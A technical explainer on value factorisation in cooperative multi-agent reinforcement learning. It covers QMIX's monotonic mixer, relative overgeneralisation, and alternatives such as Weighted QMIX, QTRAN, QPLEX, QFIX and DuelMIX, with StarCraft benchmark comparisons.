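Hu and colleagues attribute the gain from Adam to its momentum, which lets the network make full use of the many fresh episodes from parallel games. Earlier work had found that QMIX trained badly on parallel games, and switching to Adam fixed this. Widening the recurrent layer helped more than widening the mixer.

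The one-step target y relies on the network's own estimate of everything after the next reward, and that estimate is poor early in training. An n-step target adds up n real rewards before it uses the estimate, and Q(λ) averages these targets over all n with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0.6, the one-step target gets 40% of the weight, the two-step target 24% and the three-step target 14.4%. With a larger λ, the targets depend less on the estimate but are noisier, because they include more of the chance events of each fight.

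Multi-step targets are also a reason to keep the buffer small, because the real rewards in an old episode followed from actions the marines chose back then, some of which they would no longer choose. Peng's Q(λ), the variant Hu and colleagues used, is known to converge only when the policy that collected the data stays close to the one being learned. In their test, the better buffer size was 5,000 episodes, the size QMIX originally used.

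The finding on exploration may not apply to other tasks. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports preliminary experiments in which a higher exploration rate did not help the original QMIX, although it did help a version without the monotonicity constraint.

Tuning these settings for each scenario, except the number of parallel games, raised QMIX from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z, and from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The fight of five marines against six improved only from 84% to 90%. These are the best median scores from a search on the same scenario that was scored, so a first attempt on a new task is likely to do worse. Hu and colleagues also chose one common configuration by tuning on two scenarios: Adam, batches of 128 episodes, λ = 0.6, and ε falling over 100,000 steps, with a longer schedule only for 6h_vs_8z. That configuration scored 100%, 84% and 75% on the first three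 scenarios, where plain QMIX had scored 3% or less.

They then did the same search for the other methods. On the nine hard and super-hard scenarios they compared, QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5% and VDN 91.2%, while four policy-gradient methods ranged from 29% to 84%. The differences among the first three are small given five runs each, and VDN beat QMIX on 6h_vs_8z, by 87% to 84%. A new mixer's lead of a few points over QMIX is therefore weak evidence that the mixer is better unless both methods were tuned equally. QPLEX's published configuration, for instance, used a mixer with 476,000 parameters, compared with 41,000 for QMIX.

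Hu and colleagues also argue that the monotonicity constraint itself helps learning. They tested this on two methods in which separate policy networks choose the actions, so IGM does not depend on the mixer. Removing the absolute value from the mixer made both methods learn more slowly in SMAC. They attribute this to the constraint halving the range of every weight, which leaves a smaller space to search. However, *Beyond Monotonicity* reports that QMIX without the constraint outperforms monotonic methods when exploration is nearly greedy. The two experiments used different learning methods and targets, so they do not settle whether the constraint helps QMIX's own training.

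Hu and colleagues released their code as PyMARL2, a successor to PyMARL, the framework that Rashid and colleagues published with SMAC. Baisero and colleagues still used PyMARL2 for their 2026 SMACv2 comparisons, with its versions of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX as baselines, and ran tests on the cooking game Overcooked in a second framework, JaxMARL. Settings may differ between experiments that use the same codebase, because any experiment can override the defaults. Anyone comparing two sets of results should therefore check the optimiser, λ, the buffer size and the exploration schedule in both. *Beyond Monotonicity* also uses multi-step targets, but it evaluates the action the team actually took next, whereas Q(λ) uses the best one.

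### Histories in the theory, the state in the code

PyMARL, PyMARL2 and JaxMARL all compute QMIX's mixer weights from the true state, but IGM is usually stated for a team value that depends only on the joint history and joint action. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IGM guarantee still holds when the mixer uses the state.

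The joint action that maximises Q_tot(**τ**, s, **u**) in each state need not be the best one given what the agents have observed. Suppose two states are equally likely given everything the marines have seen. Going left is worth 10 in one state and −10 in the other, going right is the reverse, and holding position is worth 5 in both. Marines who cannot tell the states apart should hold, because left and right each average 0. But a team value that depends on the state never ranks holding first, since either left or right is worth 10. The correct condition is that the agents' individually best actions maximise the average of Q_tot(**τ**, s, **u**) over the states that are possible given **τ**.

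The constraint that limits QMIX also makes it meet this condition. Its weights are non-negative in every state, so the same joint action has the highest team value in every state and in any average over states. In the earlier example, if X and Y are equally likely, the four averages are 4.00, 2.17, 5.25 and 3.37, and the highest is still for marine 1 attacking and marine 2 retreating. Marchesini and colleagues prove the same for QPLEX. They could not extend the argument to Weighted QMIX, which gives better joint actions more weight in the loss. The existing theory for Weighted QMIX assumes that every agent sees the full state.

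QPLEX's code is also less expressive than the published method. In theory, QPLEX can represent every team value compatible with IGM, but that result needs mixing weights that depend on the joint history, and the code computes them from the state. For a fixed state and joint action, the code's team value is then a sum with one term per agent, each depending only on that agent's own history. If two marines each have two possible histories, the team values form a two-by-two table whose diagonals must have equal totals, the same restriction that made VDN fail in the two-step game. The correct values need not obey it. Baisero and colleagues nevertheless note that state-based versions often perform well, and they used one for their own method.

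Marchesini and colleagues designed DuelMIX to recover the full class. Each agent network outputs a value for its history and an advantage for each action, which measures how far that action falls short of the agent's best one. The mixer combines the advantages with positive weights, which preserves each agent's ranking of its actions. The weights on the history values depend on both the joint history and the state, and they can have any sign because the history values do not affect the choice of action.

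The proof that DuelMIX represents every team value compatible with IGM seems to have a gap. The weights on the advantages still depend only on the state and the joint action. The difference in value between a joint action and the best one is therefore still a sum of terms, one for each agent's history, so the diagonal argument applies to DuelMIX as it does to QPLEX.

They tested DuelMIX on SMACLite, a lightweight version of SMAC, with ten runs per method. A return of 20 means that the team defeated every enemy. They also replaced the state in the mixer with random noise or with zeros:

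| Scenario and mixer input | QMIX | QPLEX | DuelMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, state | 16.0 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, noise | 12.4 | 13.9 | 17.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, zeros | 11.4 | 14.4 | 17.0 |
| 5s10z, state | 15.8 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| 5s10z, noise | 9.2 | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| 5s10z, zeros | 8.0 | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| 7sz, state | 16.7 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| 7sz, noise | 12.7 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 7sz, zeros | 12.0 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

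With the state, DuelMIX had the highest average return on all three of these maps and on most of the seven maps tested. Some of the gaps are within the spread between runs, which was as large as 2.7 for both QMIX and QPLEX on the first map. The baselines also kept most of their original settings, and the study by Hu and colleagues shows how much settings can affect results.

DuelMIX also did best on Box Pushing, a grid task in which each of two agents sees only the cell in front of it. Pushing the large box to the goal earns 100 points and requires both agents, while a small box earns 10 and requires one. Agents trained with the older methods wandered until one happened to deliver a small box. The DuelMIX agents did better by going straight to the small boxes and pushing them at the same time, but they still missed the 100 points for the large box.

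QMIX scored 3.6 to 7.8 points lower without the state, consistent with the poor results of Rashid and colleagues' state-free version on the even match. Much of the loss on 5s10z came from the settings, though. After Marchesini and colleagues retuned QMIX for the new inputs, it scored 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros, about one point below its score with the state. Retuned QPLEX scored 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with zeros, above the 16.2 it scored with the state.

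## Recognising errors caused by the monotonic mixer

Better settings can close many of the gaps between mixers, but they cannot remove the monotonic constraint, which makes each marine rank its own actions the same way whatever its teammates do at that step. For some payoffs, the correct ranking depends on what the teammates do. Suppose an enemy kills any marine that attacks it alone but dies if two attack together. Attacking is then marine 1's best action if marine 2 also attacks, and its worst if marine 2 holds back.

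A payoff of this kind is non-monotonic because an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, call a payoff non-monotonic if, for some agent, there are two combinations of teammates' actions under which its own actions cannot be ranked the same way. A monotonic mixer can represent the result if marine 1 sees marine 2 attack and joins in a moment later, rather than at the same step, because marine 1's history then includes the attack. This is one reason SMAC suits QMIX. According to *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changing one unit's action for a single step has little effect on a fight.

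### A wrong fit that does no harm

Rashid and colleagues give a small non-monotonic game in which two agents each choose A or B. The reward is 2 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. Each agent does better by matching its teammate, getting 2 rather than 1 if the teammate plays A and 8 rather than 1 if the teammate plays B.

A monotonic mixer has to use one ranking for both cases. If B ranks higher for both agents, the value of "both A" cannot exceed that of either mixed pair. The closest fit therefore gives all three pairs a value of 4/3, the average of 2, 1 and 1, and gives "both B" a value of 8. The squared errors add up to 2/3, compared with at least 24.5 for any other ranking.

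Three of the four values are wrong, but the agents still choose correctly, and the maximum used in the temporal-difference target is also correct. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weighted QMIX* that any fit that exactly minimises the error and ranks the truly best joint action first also gives that action its true value. An imperfect fit therefore doesn't prove that the team is losing reward.

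### A wrong fit that costs the team the best action

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tests factorisation with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability p. If agent 1 plays A, it earns 8 with probability p and −12 otherwise, an average of 20p − 12. If it plays B or C, it earns −12 whenever agent 2 plays A and 0 otherwise, an average of −12p. Action A has the higher average only if 20p − 12 > −12p, or p > 0.375.

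| Situation | p | Average for A | Average for B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, all actions random | 0.333 | −5.33 | −4.00 |
| Team settled on a safe pair, ε = 0.05 | 0.017 | −11.67 | −0.20 |
| Team settled on the best pair, ε = 0.05 | 0.967 | 7.33 | −11.60 |

At the start, A looks only slightly worse than the alternatives. But an agent that learns from these averages plays A less often, which lowers p for its teammate and makes A look even worse. Once the team settles on a safe pair, both agents play A at the same time in only about one in 3,600 steps. When one agent tries A, the other nearly always plays something else, and the team receives a reward of −12.

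More random exploration does not help a team in this position. Its agents play A only when exploring, so p is ε/3, which is at most 1/3 even if every action is random. A team that has already settled on the best pair stays there for any ε below about 0.94, so the outcome depends on where the agents start.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on a safe joint action because the best one looks bad when averaged over their teammates' other actions. Independent learners and VDN have no protection against this because they rank actions by these averages. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on the game for 20,000 random steps, its agents chose C and B.

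A monotonic mixer can do better than rank actions by their averages, because it can bend. In this game, QMIX's failure has more to do with training than with what the mixer can represent:

| Joint action | Payoff | QMIX as trained | Closest monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −8.08 | 8 |
| Only one plays A | −12 | −8.08 | −6 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 320 | 288 |

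The trained values come from Son and colleagues, and the last column comes from trying every ranking. QMIX gave all five joint actions that include A about the same value, close to their average of −8, and its agents chose a safe pair. But when all nine joint actions are equally common, the lowest-error fit ranks the best pair first.

Gradient descent probably missed this fit because of its first steps. The average payoff over all nine joint actions is −4.44. Once the team value is near that level, it is on average 0.89 too high when an agent plays A and 0.44 too low when it plays B or C. Training therefore lowers the utility of A and raises the utilities of B and C, and the mixer then fits its values to that ranking. Even an exact fit would rank the best pair first only while each agent plays A more than about 32% of the time, and a team that has begun to avoid A soon plays it less often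 than that.

*Weighted QMIX* uses the same game as an example of a best fit that selects the wrong joint action. The fit it prints assigns −12 to every joint action that includes A. Its squared error is 400, so it is not the best fit. The general point is still correct, as a slightly changed game in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows. That version raises the payoff for "both B" from 0 to 3 and for "both C" to 5. The closest monotonic fit then selects "both C", with a squared error of 326, while any fit that ranks the joint action worth 8 first has an error of at least 410. QMIX would therefore pick the wrong pair in this version even with perfect optimisation and data that cover every joint action equally.

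The same pattern appears in longer tasks. Son and colleagues trained teams of two and four predators to hunt prey on a grid. The team earned 1 if at least two predators caught a prey together and lost P if one caught it alone. If a partner joins in with probability q, trying to catch the prey has a higher expected reward than staying away only when q > P/(1 + P), which is 1/3 for P = 0.5 and 0.6 for P = 1.5. VDN and QMIX learned to hunt at the lowest penalty. At the higher penalties, teams of four learned to run away from the prey.

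### MAVEN and random exploration

Mahajan and colleagues argued that when QMIX misses a reward, more exploration can make the problem worse. Their example is another game with three actions per agent, where the reward is 10.4 if both agents play A, 0 if one plays A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. When every joint action was equally common, QMIX learned to play C with both agents, which gives 10. The loss is small here, but they proved that it can be much larger. If the common reward is R and the best is R + δ, then for two agents with three actions QMIX misses the best joint action for any δ up to R/2. With R = 10, it would still choose a reward of 10 when the best was 15.

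Mahajan and colleagues also analysed ε-greedy exploration with a fixed number of training steps. They proved a lower bound on the probability that QMIX learns the worse policy, and this bound rises with ε. They concluded that more exploration makes QMIX less likely to find the best action. A rising lower bound does not prove that the probability itself rises, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. Random exploration fills the data with poor joint actions, and the mixer has to fit those at the expense of the best one.

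Their remedy, MAVEN, replaces independent random actions with exploration that the whole team commits to for an episode. At the start of each episode, a higher-level policy looks at the initial state and draws a shared number or label, z. Every agent's utilities depend on z, so each value of z gives the team a different joint behaviour and a separate monotonic fit. An extra training objective rewards behaviours from which z can be inferred, because otherwise all values of z might lead to the same play. Rashid and colleagues point out that the team needs the initial state and one message at the first step to share z, so execution is not fully decentralised.

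In a ten-step game that opens with a non-monotonic choice, QMIX got stuck on a plan with a return of 10, while MAVEN found the best plan, with a return of 13 (medians over 20 runs). Mahajan and colleagues also built a StarCraft map on which two marines could reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one. When they closed the short corridor halfway through training, MAVEN switched to the long one and QMIX did not recover.

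On SMAC, MAVEN did much better than QMIX on two of the hardest scenarios, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and about as well on easier ones. The monotonic constraint cannot have been what kept QMIX's win rate near zero on those two, because QMIX won more than 90% of fights on both after Hu and colleagues tuned it. In 2019, before that tuning, MAVEN's results looked like evidence that the constraint was holding QMIX back in StarCraft. The matrix games are better evidence for Mahajan and colleagues' argument, because the games' payoffs are known exactly.

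### Two equally good joint actions

A different problem arises when several joint actions are equally good. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the XOR game, in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Swapping the labels of one agent's actions turns this into the earlier problem of two marines who must shoot the same one of two identical enemies. Maintaining machinery with a backup can have the same structure. If one working component is enough, each agent's repair is worth its cost only if the other agent does not repair. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses such a repair-or-do-nothing game to show the limits of both VDN and QMIX.

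Fu and colleagues proved that no method satisfying IGM can represent the XOR payoffs. If agent 1's utility is higher for action 1, then by IGM the joint action (2, 1) cannot have the highest team value, although its payoff is 1. The same argument applies to agent 2. If both agents are indifferent, IGM makes all four joint actions best, so all four must have the same team value, although two have a payoff of 0. Fu and colleagues also fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the payoffs, and none reached zero error.

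The proof relies on the strict form of IGM, in which the agents' best actions must account for every best joint action. The weaker subset form requires only that the agents' best actions combine into a best joint action, so agent 1 can prefer action 1 and agent 2 action 2, because (1, 2) is one of the two best joint actions. QMIX's closest fit meets this weaker requirement. According to Rashid and colleagues, it gives one of the good pairs its true value of 1 and the other three joint actions 1/3 each. There are two such fits, one for each good pair, and either lets the team earn 1. VDN is more at risk of failing because, on random data, its sum gives all four joint actions 0.5, and each agent must break the tie alone.

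Fu and colleagues built a longer task, Bridge, in which agents have to stick with the same choice for many steps. Two agents must swap sides across a bridge that is too narrow for them to pass each other, so one must step aside, and it does not matter which. The best possible score is −0.48. Over three runs, QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, with large differences between runs. Fu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so Bridge is only suggestive evidence that the XOR problem explains the failures.

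Their alternative is policy gradient learning, which adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly and favours actions that lead to above-average returns. It doesn't need a team value that satisfies IGM. They proved that two agents with separate policies can learn an optimal solution to the XOR game this way. Separate policies also reached the best score on Bridge. Agents that share one policy and cannot tell themselves apart cannot solve XOR, because if each plays action 1 with probability α, their actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half.

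Adding the agent's identity to the shared policy's input removes this obstacle. In SMAC, with five marines against six, the win rate was 89% with the identity and 35% without it. QMIX's agents already receive the identity, and tuned QMIX did about as well on this scenario, so the result is little evidence on whether policy gradients beat value factorisation there. Giving each agent its own network also solves XOR, but in larger teams each network learns from less data. In MMM2, a scenario with ten agents, separate networks won 13% of fights and a shared network with identities won 91%.

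Policy gradients also have the more basic limit that they do not cure relative overgeneralisation. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, if two agents start with equal probabilities, action A earns −5.33 on average, below the overall average of −4.44. The gradient therefore lowers the probability of A, and the agents drift towards a safe pair of actions, as value-based learners do. Policy gradients handle XOR because both good joint actions are easy to find and the agents only have to settle on one.

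Separate policies also learn only one of the good solutions, and which one depends on the starting point. To learn them all, Fu and colleagues let agents choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices at that step. In a game with four agents and 24 winning joint actions out of 256, this method found all 24, whereas separate policies found one. But it requires agents to broadcast their choices instantly, which the Dec-POMDP model does not allow. It also learns more slowly, particularly with many agents.

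### Signs in a training run

In a real task nobody has the payoff table, so the clearest warning of a mixer error is a very good joint action that appears often in the data but never becomes part of the team's greedy play. In Son and colleagues' 20,000 random steps, the best pair of actions would have come up about 2,200 times, and QMIX still did not choose it. If the joint action never appeared in the data, the problem is exploration. With five marines choosing from 12 actions each, random play produces any particular joint action only once in about 250,000 steps.

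A simulator that can save and restore states allows a direct check. An experimenter can restore a state where the team did unusually well, force the joint action it took, let the agents continue greedily, and average the return over many runs. The same test is then run with the joint action the team now prefers. If the earlier action reliably gives a higher return, the experimenter can change one marine's action while holding the others fixed, and repeat this with different teammate actions. If the ranking of that marine's actions by return reverses, the payoff is non-monotonic in that state. A higher return from the earlier action in one state does not by itself show that the mixer caused the error, because a marine may also pass over a good action when its history does not reveal when that action is good.

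The average training loss can hide the problem. Suppose a team has settled on a safe pair of actions in the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, with ε = 0.05. The closest fit that ranks A last values the best pair at about −11.8, nearly 20 points too low. But that pair is so rare that the average squared error is only about 0.11. Ranking A first would raise it to about 4.6, roughly 40 times as much, so minimising the loss on these data leads to the wrong choice. The error on the best pair shows up only after sorting the samples by reward and looking at the highest ones separately. In those samples, the target will keep exceeding the team value however long training lasts.

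Random rewards and underfitting can also cause errors on rare samples. Training a second value network on the same data, with no restriction on the signs of its weights, can separate these causes from the mixer's limits. If the second network fits the rare high rewards and the monotonic one does not, the monotonic constraint is the likely cause. As the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8 shows, this difference in fit matters only if it changes which joint action has the highest estimated value.

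Results that change with the exploration schedule are a weaker sign of the monotonic constraint, because too little exploration or too few training steps can also make results sensitive to ε. Son and colleagues gave ten agents a resource-sharing task, which VDN and QMIX solved when exploration declined over time. Both did much worse when every action stayed random. Rashid and colleagues found that on a StarCraft scenario with 24 units per side, QMIX failed when ε fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, while two versions of Weighted QMIX won with either schedule. But on the corridor scenario, QMIX needed the longer schedule to win at all. In tuning experiments by Hu and colleagues, longer exploration also helped in some cases and hurt in others.

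When the builder controls the reward, the cleanest test is to change only the penalty for failing to coordinate. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* did this with eight predators, using penalties of 0, 2 and 5 points for a lone capture. Every method did well without the penalty, but as it grew, QMIX's agents stopped trying to capture prey and their return fell to about zero. The agents' sight and the rules of movement stayed the same, so the penalty explains the change, but this does not show that the mixer is the only cause. In Rashid and colleagues' tests of the same task with a penalty of 2, QPLEX also failed, as did MADDPG and MASAC, which train separate policy networks and put no monotonic limit on the team value.

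## Choosing a more expressive mixer

If tests like these suggest that the monotonic constraint is the problem, several methods can replace plain QMIX. Weighted QMIX keeps the mixer and changes the loss. QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX aim to represent every team value compatible with IGM, and a more radical method drops the constraint. Multi-round factorisation and coordination graphs let agents exchange messages during execution, before they act.

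### Weighted QMIX

QMIX's loss penalises errors in the value of every joint action, in proportion to how often each one occurs in the data. Rashid and colleagues argue that the agents only need to rank the best joint action first. A monotonic team value can do that for any joint action by giving each agent's part of it the highest utility. Weighted QMIX therefore keeps the monotonic mixer and multiplies each squared error by a weight, which is 1 for joint actions that might be the best and a smaller number, α, for the rest.

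To tell which joint actions might be best, the method trains a second team value, Q̂, with its own agent networks and a mixer that has no sign constraint. Both team values learn from the same target:

y = r + γ Q̂(s′, **τ**′, **u**′), where **u**′ is the joint action with the highest Q_tot

Training picks the next joint action by maximising the monotonic value Q_tot, which takes little computation, and uses the unrestricted value Q̂ to estimate what that joint action is worth. Central weighting gives full weight to the team's current greedy joint action and to any joint action whose target exceeds Q̂'s estimate for the greedy one. Optimistic weighting gives full weight whenever Q_tot is below the target. Execution works as in QMIX, since the agents use only the agent networks that feed Q_tot. Training needs roughly twice as many networks as QMIX, and the reduced weight α is one more setting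 to tune.

For agents that all see the full state, Rashid and colleagues proved that some α above zero makes the fit recover the best joint action, whatever the payoffs, and that Q̂ then converges to the optimal values. The theorem seems to hold only if a tie for first place counts as success. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a game in which the team cannot settle on the best joint action for any α. A smaller game shows how this can happen:

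| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 8 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −20 | 6 |

The best pair of actions has a weight of 1, and the other three pairs have a weight of α. If the mixer ranks A above B for agent 2, it cannot give the pair worth −20 a lower value than the pair worth 6, so it gives both a value of −7, with a weighted squared error of 338α. If it ranks B above A, it only has to give the pairs worth 10 and 8 the same value, with an error of 4α/(1 + α). The second error is smaller for every α, so the mixer ranks B above A. The best pair then ties for the highest team value, but agent 2 chooses B because its own utility is higher for B, and the team earns 8.

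Partial observability causes a separate problem, which appears even when the earlier case of marines that cannot tell two equally likely states apart is reduced to one marine. Holding gives a certain reward of 5, while left and right each give 10 in one state and −10 in the other, so the marine should hold. With ordinary squared errors, the closest monotonic fit narrowly ranks holding first, with a total error of 212.5 against 216.7 for ranking left first. Optimistic weighting with α = 0.1 reverses the order, because it gives little weight to the mixer's overestimate of left in the state where left gives −10. The total error is then 37.3 for ranking left first and 39.6 for ranking holding first, so the marine goes left and earns 0 on average instead of 5.

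The evidence for Weighted QMIX is strongest on tasks that penalise agents for acting alone. In the predator-prey task with a penalty of 2, both weightings learned to hunt, and did so faster than QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. On SMAC, the gains came mostly with longer exploration. When ε fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, both weightings beat every baseline on two of the easier scenarios, and only Weighted QMIX learned a good policy on 6h_vs_8z, although Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX later won most fights there. On corridor, Weighted QMIX did badly until Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture of its second network, Q̂, so adding this network can cause failures as well as provide information.

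### QTRAN

Son and colleagues proposed QTRAN in the paper that introduced the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0. It learns an unrestricted joint value, Q_jt, alongside the agents' utilities and a correction term, V. Write **ū** for the joint action made up of each agent's own best action. QTRAN asks that

Q_1(u_1) + … + Q_n(u_n) + V ≥ Q_jt(**u**) for every joint action, with equality at **ū**

This is enough for IGM, because no joint action has a larger sum of utilities than **ū**, so none can have a larger Q_jt. The sum only has to stay above the values of poor joint actions, not match them.

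*Beyond Monotonicity* trained QTRAN on a version of the same game in which the best pair, both A, pays 12. Agent 1's learned utilities for A, B and C were 6.0, 0.1 and 0.6, and agent 2's were 6.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The utilities for both A sum to 12.3, so V is 12 − 12.3 = −0.3. For both B, the left side of the inequality, the summed utilities plus V, is 0, which equals the payoff. If agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, the left side is 5.9 and the payoff is −12, which the inequality allows.

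QTRAN adds a penalty to the loss whenever a sampled joint action violates the condition, instead of building the condition into the mixer. Until the penalties reach zero, the agents' choices may not maximise Q_jt, and most of the 248,832 joint actions never appear in the data. Son and colleagues also argued that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for IGM, up to a rescaling of the utilities, but Baisero and colleagues point out that the proof establishes only that one suitable rescaling exists.

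QTRAN solved both matrix games in *Beyond Monotonicity* but performed poorly in StarCraft and a football simulator. In the SMAC comparison of *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it had the worst final win rate in five scenarios and the best in one. These comparisons did not isolate the reason. The soft penalties are the obvious candidate, but the extra networks and loss terms also add settings that could be badly tuned.

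### QPLEX

QPLEX puts the condition back into the architecture. It splits each agent's utility into V_i(τ_i), the utility of the agent's best action, and an advantage, A_i(τ_i, u_i) = Q_i(τ_i, u_i) − V_i(τ_i). The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. In simplified form, the team value is

Q_tot(**τ**, **u**) = V_tot(**τ**) + Σ_i λ_i(**τ**, **u**) A_i(τ_i, u_i), with every λ_i > 0

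If every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are 0 and Q_tot equals V_tot. Any other joint action adds at least one negative term, so IGM holds for any positive weights. The weights can also depend on the joint action, which QMIX does not allow. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, let V_tot be 8 and let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B or C. If exactly one agent chooses B or C, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. All nine values then match the payoffs, and each agent still prefers A.

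The added expressiveness makes the mixer larger and more complex. The published method also rescales every utility with a further set of positive weights and offsets, and it computes the λ_i with an attention network. On SMACv2, its mixer has roughly four times as many parameters as QMIX's.

QPLEX can represent a larger class of functions than QMIX but has not consistently outperformed it. QPLEX failed the predator-prey task with a penalty of 2, and it scored slightly below QMIX on SMAC when both were tuned equally. *Beyond Monotonicity* also counts QPLEX as a failure on the matrix games, because its values for poor joint actions were far off (about −44 where the payoff was 0). But choosing actions only requires ranking the best pair of actions first, which QPLEX's agents did in both games, and QPLEX's value for that pair was within 0.1 of the truth.

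### QFIX

Baisero and colleagues asked which part of QPLEX actually does the work. They reduced IGM to one condition: a joint action falls short of the best team value exactly when at least one agent's action falls short of that agent's own best. This also repairs a slip in the condition published with QPLEX, which would have accepted two indifferent agents in a game where only matching actions are best. QPLEX itself never had this fault. Any team value that meets the condition has the form

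Q_tot(**τ**, **u**) = w(**τ**, **u**) · f(A_1, …, A_n) + b(**τ**), with w > 0

where f is 0 when all the advantages are 0 and negative otherwise. One positive weight for the whole team is therefore enough, in place of QPLEX's one per agent. In the matrix game above, f can be the plain sum of the advantages. It is −1 when one agent leaves A and −2 when both do, so the same weights of 20 and 4 reproduce every payoff.

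QFIX turns this into a thin layer on top of an existing mixer, and the version that worked best in practice adds a correction to the old team value:

Q_tot = Q_old + w · A_old + b, with w > −1

Q_old is the team value from VDN or QMIX, and A_old is how far Q_old falls below its maximum. When w and b are 0, the new team value equals Q_old, so training can start near a method that already works. Q+FIX-sum corrects VDN, and Q+FIX-mono corrects QMIX. A third variant, Q+FIX-lin, has one weight per agent, like QPLEX.

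An important implementation detail is that, during training, the code treats A_old inside the correction as a constant, so no gradient passes through it to the agents. QPLEX's code does the same. Baisero and colleagues hypothesise that this helps because the gradient for an agent's advantages would otherwise carry a factor of w + 1, which is close to zero when w is near −1 and outweighs everything else when w is large. They say that nobody fully understands why it helps.

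They compared the methods on nine SMACv2 scenarios (three StarCraft races, with 5, 10 or 20 units a side), with five runs each. The Q+FIX variants improved on VDN and QMIX overall and finished marginally ahead of QPLEX, whose results collapsed late in training on some scenarios. Q+FIX-sum was the only method more likely than not to beat each of the others in a randomly chosen pair of runs, by a statistically significant margin. It also had a smaller mixer than QMIX:

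| Mixer parameters (Protoss) | 5 units a side | 20 units a side |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 743,000 |
| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 140,000 |

The extra parameters of Q+FIX-mono do not explain its lead over QMIX. Baisero and colleagues enlarged QMIX's mixer more than fourfold, to 166,000 parameters on the smallest Protoss scenario, and QMIX performed as before. Q+FIX-mono also performed as before when they reduced it to 29,000 parameters.

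The gains can't be credited to full coverage of IGM, though, because the SMACv2 experiments used a version that cannot represent the whole IGM class. It computed w and b from the true state instead of the joint history, to match the existing code for QMIX and QPLEX. The ranking of the older methods also depends on the metric. By final return, QPLEX came first, followed by QMIX and then VDN. By win rate, QPLEX came last, and VDN and QMIX were about level. The Q+FIX variants did well on both metrics.

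In Overcooked, where agents cook and deliver meals together, every agent sees the whole kitchen, so missing information is not a factor. With 20 runs per layout, the Q+FIX variants matched or beat every baseline on all five layouts. This time Q+FIX-mono did best, with its largest gains on the two hardest layouts. QMIX did worse than VDN on some layouts, which Baisero and colleagues attribute to tasks that agents can finish without tight coordination. The comparison omits QPLEX because they had no implementation of it for Overcooked.

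The IGM guarantees of new mixers deserve checking. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, build a mixer from continued fractions that can model interactions among many agents while growing only linearly with team size. To satisfy IGM, they make each layer's output non-negative, but each layer also takes the reciprocal of the absolute value of its input. A layer fed with Q_1 + Q_2 outputs 1/2 when the utilities add up to 2 and 1/3 when they add up to 3. A higher utility can therefore lower the output, so non-negative outputs do not make the mixer monotonic. With a small team, a builder can test IGM by listing every joint action at a few sampled steps and checking that the agents' individual best actions together have the highest Q_tot.

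### Removing the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* removes the absolute values from QMIX's mixer and changes nothing else in the architecture. The mixer can then represent any payoffs, but it can also fit them when the utilities rank the actions in the wrong order. Suppose a single marine has an action A worth 8 and an action B worth 0. If its utility Q is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the mixer computes 8 − 8Q, both team values are correct, but the marine chooses B because B has the higher utility.

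The paper mainly argues that nearly greedy exploration steers training away from solutions that violate IGM. The analysis covers a game with a single state, a fixed payoff table and one best joint action. Each agent has a unique preferred action and usually takes it, choosing each other action with a small probability that depends on that action's utility. The loss weights each joint action by how often the agents currently choose it, so the weights shift as the utilities change. The paper's theorem is that every exact fit violating IGM is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Exact fits that satisfy IGM are stable.

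The first half of that theorem cannot be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so an exact fit gives its minimum value of zero, and no direction leads downhill from there, whatever the exploration. For example, the upside-down marine expects and receives 0 when it plays B, and expects and receives 8 when it tries A, so it has no error to learn from. Nearly greedy exploration may still affect which solution training reaches before the fit becomes exact, and that might explain the good experimental results, but the theorem does not show this.

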